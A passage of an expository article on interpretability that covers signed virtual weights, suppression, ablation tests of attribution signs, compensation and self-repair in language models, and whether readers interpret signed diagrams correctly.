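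A large weight to a token has little effect if the rest of the model makes that token very unlikely. For example, if the source's activation is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 130 times as much.

The model's attempt to spell ACETYLCHOLINE is an example. After the token "IN", the correct continuation is "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a logit favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model push "utions" down. Any effect it does have makes the predictions worse. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second,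 and both are plausible continuations of a word in capitals.

Large weights are sometimes reliable. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights favoured pieces of Chinese characters and the strongest negative ones suppressed tokens in the Latin alphabet, as expected. The largest positive weights were also among the most helpful. Sorting by effectiveness can still leave some interference. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, some harmful weights stayed near the top of the list.

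Another feature shows how a list of weights can suggest the wrong mechanism even when the important weights are real. The feature responds strongly to line breaks in certain blocks of code and weakly to some other whitespace tokens. Yet its weight from the line-break token is surprisingly small, and its strongest negative weights come from the other whitespace tokens, including some that it responds to weakly.

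Nearby code such as "public" excites the feature through attention, about equally at line breaks and at other whitespace. Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens counteract this excitation, so the feature responds mainly to line breaks. As with the car detector, suppression makes the feature selective, so its excitatory inputs alone don't explain how it works. The largest positive weights come from a token's position in the text, but an opposite signal through attention roughly cancels their variation.

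Turner and colleagues measure effects like this by removal rather than with the gradient, because the gradient would attribute no effect to the weights that turn a feature off.

Across the whole model, the vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and most harmful weights were less effective. Negative weights accounted for about 30% of the total effectiveness, so suppression is a substantial part of what this model does.

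Turner and colleagues also removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the model's error in nats, a unit of information. The intact model's error on new text was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Weights removed | Increase in error | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 0.01 nats | about 99 million |
| 85% | about 0.07 nats | about 50 million |

A drawing could therefore leave out most of the connections with little loss of accuracy. Removing the smallest weights instead did much worse overall. But 50 million connections is still about 17 times the original model's parameter count, so removing interference isn't enough to make even this tiny model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of features would need fewer connections.

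### What a reader can infer from a large weight

A large negative virtual weight means that this route lowers the target's pre-activation whenever the source has a positive activation. This suppression matters only if the source is sometimes active while something else is exciting the target, which the weight doesn't show. Other routes between the same two units may also outweigh this one. A large positive weight needs the same checks, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows.

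The weight's size is an even less reliable guide than its sign. The line-break feature depends on a token whose weight would be too small to appear in most drawings, so a missing line doesn't show that two units are unconnected in practice. Before describing a source as a suppressor, a researcher should collect texts on which it is active, including some where the target is inactive, and check whether the target would have been more active without the source.

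## Testing whether the signs are right

A drawing may contain hundreds of coloured lines, so checking one suspected suppressor on a few inputs tests only a small part of it. Each line is a prediction. If a line is blue, the target's pre-activation should fall when the source's activation rises. Researchers can test this directly because they can change any unit in an artificial network and rerun the network on the same input.

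### A test procedure

1. Before running anything, write down the source, the target, the baseline, and the predicted sign and size of the effect.
2. Raise the source's activation slightly, then lower it slightly. Record the target's pre-activation and the network's output each time.
3. Set the source to its baseline and record both again.
4. Repeat this on many inputs, including some on which the target is silent.
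5. Report the share of effects whose sign matched the prediction. Separately, report how well the sizes matched, for example with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and measured effects come in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
6. Do the same for random connections between the same layers, and for the connections of the most active sources.

Sign and size need separate reports because a method can get one right and the other wrong. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared methods for explaining models built from decision trees and found notable differences in both sign and size. A sign error in a drawing shows a suppressor as an exciter, whereas a size error changes the thickness of a line. Effects close to zero can change sign for trivial reasons, so it makes sense to set a minimum size in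 advance and count only the signs of effects above it.

If 80% of the effects are positive, a method with 80% sign agreement does no better than guessing "positive" every time. Removing connections at random shows how much the output changes when any connection is missing. Removing connections from the most active sources tests whether the signed scores improve on a plain picture of activations. Melander and colleagues also made this comparison when they switched off channels in ResNet-50.

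### The test on the small network

The small network's output is 4, and its gradient with respect to A is −2, so raising A from 4 to 5 should lower the output by 2. When A is raised, P falls from 3 to 2.5, Q rises from 2 to 3, and R stays at zero, so the output falls to 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2, as predicted.

Removal gives different sizes:

| Source | Gradient × activation | Output without the source | Removal effect |
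|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 14 | −10 |
| B | +10 | −4 | +8 |
| C | +2 | 2 | +2 |

All three signs agree, but the sizes agree only for C, because removing A or B moves other units across their ReLU thresholds. As A falls from 4 to 2, the output rises by 2 per unit of A, from 4 to 8. At A = 2, Q becomes inactive and R is about to become active. As A falls from 2 to 0, the output rises by 3 per unit, from 8 to 14. The gradient at A = 4 reflects only the first slope. As B falls, the slope becomes shallower instead. The output drops by 5 per unit of B until B reaches 0.5, where P becomes inactive, and by only 1 per unit after that.

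The gradient scores add up to the output of 4, but the removal effects add up to 0. Removal effects don't have to add up to any particular value, because each removal leaves a different set of units active. For example, A's effect includes the 4 that R would add to the output if A were removed, although R adds nothing on the actual image.

The agreement in sign is weak evidence because each source's routes to the output all have the same sign in this network. Every route from A crosses exactly one negative weight, so A can never raise the output, whichever units are on. All the routes from B and C are positive. In a network where a source has routes of both signs, changing the source slightly and removing it can give opposite signs for its effect.

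Ranking the sources by activation gives A, B, C, which matches the order of their removal effects, while ranking them by gradient score puts B first. With only three sources, this could easily be chance. But activation doesn't give signs, and treating every active source as positive would give A the wrong sign.

### An exhaustive test in a model of the fly visual system

Most networks have too many connections to remove one by one. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, used a small enough network, flyvis, which follows the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's visual system. It has 64 cell types and 604 connections, each representing all the contacts from one cell type to another. Other researchers had trained 50 versions of it to estimate motion from film, and Dhawan ran this test on ten of them.

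He measured how much each of the 604 connections affected the network's motion estimate for two kinds of moving stripes. For each connection, he replaced the signal with zero, with its average on other films, or with its value on the other stimulus. He then compared the measured effects with the scores from two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and edge attribution patching. Edge attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a connection's signal.

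One measure was AUROC, the probability that a connection from the true top 20 gets a higher score than one from outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5. Another measure was precision, the share of a method's own top 20 that belongs to the true top 20. A random choice would score about 0.03.

| Method | Baseline of the score | Baseline of the test | Rank correlation (first stimulus) | AUROC | Precision |
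|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | average | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | average | average | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | average | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | average | average | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

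AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every comparison, while precision ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. Precision can be much lower than AUROC because unimportant connections far outnumber important ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.97, a connection from the true top 20 has about 18 of the 584 connections outside it ranked above it on average. At the reported precision, a drawing of the 20 highest-scoring connections would contain between 9 and 13 of the right ones. Both figures measure only how well a method finds the important connections, not how often the signs agree.

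The baseline had little effect on which connections looked important but a large effect on their sizes. When the score used a baseline of zero and the test used an average, the rank correlation for edge attribution patching fell from about 0.9 to 0.19. Using the same baseline for both brought it back to 0.88.

In the small network, such a mismatch can reverse a sign. Suppose again that A's average activation is 5. With a zero baseline, A's score is −8. Replacing A with its average lowers the output from 4 to 2, so A's measured effect is +2. A tester would record a sign error, although each number is correct for its own baseline.

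Dhawan predicted before the runs that the missed connections would be disproportionately inhibitory, but the evidence doesn't support this. With matched baselines, 44.1% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed were inhibitory, as were 50.0% of those that edge attribution patching missed, compared with 43% to 46% of all the important connections. The prediction was reasonable because gradient scores can miss suppression. If someone removes only the connection from A to R, R becomes active and the output rises from 4 to 8, but the connection's gradient score is zero because R is off before the removal.

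A less careful test would have seemed to confirm it. When he replaced each signal with its average from the same film rather than from other films, and left the scores at a zero baseline, the inhibitory shares of the misses rose to 56.0% and 63.1%. An average from the same film still contains information about that film, so the replacement doesn't fully remove the signal.

Knowing the true effect of each connection didn't explain how the connections work together. When connections were kept in order of true effect and all others were set to zero, the networks needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce at least six of eight test clips. The effect of silencing two families of motion-detecting cells also varied across the 50 versions of the network. In 40 versions, at most two of the eight clips remained intact, but two versions still reproduced six. A sign that passes the test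 in one trained network may need testing again in another, even if both have the same wiring and do the same task.

### When later components compensate

Removal can make an important unit look useless if something later in the network makes up for the loss. Suppose R's weight to the output in the worked example is −4 instead of +2. R is off, so the output is still 4 and A's gradient score is still −8. Raising A to 5 still lowers the output to 2. But removing A raises P to 5, lowers Q to 0 and raises R to 2, so the output is 10 − 0 − 8 = 2. R more than makes up for the loss of A's suppression. The removal effect is therefore +2, and A appears to support the output even though it lowers the output on this image through both P and Q.

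McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's preferred answer. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

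Compensation makes a component's total effect smaller than its direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of +0.5 on the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda looked for this compensation on ordinary text instead of selected facts. They found it in several families of models, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Setting a head to zero can change the stream's size considerably.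 For one head in the last attention layer of a small model, this could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive, and only the rescaling could have caused the increase. A test that sets units to zero in a language model can therefore give the wrong sign even when no other unit compensates.

Later work disagrees about whether compensating components are inactive until other components fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the heads in GPT-2 small that supply the missing name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. To find the backups, they ranked heads by how much more each one's removal changed the output once the main heads were gone. This ranking picked out the known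 backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. This control is stricter than removing random heads, because it rules out that any equally large disturbance would have exposed the same backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that most compensation is present before any damage. They worked with four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the judgement. They then weakened these neurons' signal step by step. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the response followed a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Of these 68 components,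 52 opposed the main neurons even in the intact model. Weakening the main signal weakened this opposition, which looks like repair. If the signal reversed strongly enough, some of the 52 supported the right answer, so a sign measured in a damaged network may not hold in the intact one. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights clearly favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that opposed the main neurons may not be typical.

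Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads, one at a time, from the language model Pythia-410M. The net contribution of the backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so.

A layer can partly cancel what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been removed from the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, and stronger contributions were corrected more strongly. A unit can therefore have a real positive effect on the stream that mostly disappears one layer later.

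Compensation matters less for a drawing of two adjacent layers, because no component lies between the source and the target's pre-activation. If the source lowers the pre-activation as predicted but removing it leaves the output unchanged, the line has the right colour and the output result needs a separate explanation. Changing the source in several small steps helps to find that explanation. In the altered network, the output rises from 4 to 8 as A falls to 2, then drops to 2 as A falls further to zero. The turning point shows where R becomes active. Removing A and R together would raise the output to 10, revealing the suppression by A that R had hidden.

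### Whether people read the signs correctly

A line can have the right sign and still mislead its reader, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate explanations by computer, and that user studies are less common and have mixed results. Most of these user studies concern the influence of input features, such as pixels or words, on a model's answer, so they don't show whether people can read excitation and suppression between hidden units.

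*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether 50 people could use maps of important pixels to tell which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They chose correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. These results are a reason for caution, although the task didn't involve signs.

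Colour may lead readers to mistake a unit's sign. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people judged the colour of a word by comparing it with the other words rather than with fixed points such as pure white. A reader of a red and blue diagram might likewise take the palest red unit for a suppressor. Bars avoid this because they start from a visible zero, but they can also confuse readers. In the user study reported in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants found charts from SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, very confusing. One complained of too many bars and numbers. The charts also drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so a reader who overlooked the scale could think that weak features were strong. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), by contrast, described bar charts of feature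 importance as easy to read, though people can find a chart easy and still misread it.

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a clear and correct chart if they misunderstand what "positive" means. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) explains that a positive SHAP value means that a feature raised the prediction, while a positive coefficient from LIME, another popular method, means that increasing the feature would raise it. The two can have opposite signs, as they do for A when its average is 5.

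A direct study would be fairly simple. One group could see the drawing with signed bars and lines, and another could see only the activations. Both groups would predict whether removing A raises or lowers P, Q, R and the output, and the researchers would score direction and size separately. Including R would be especially useful, because readers can get it right only if they understand that a silent unit may be suppressed.
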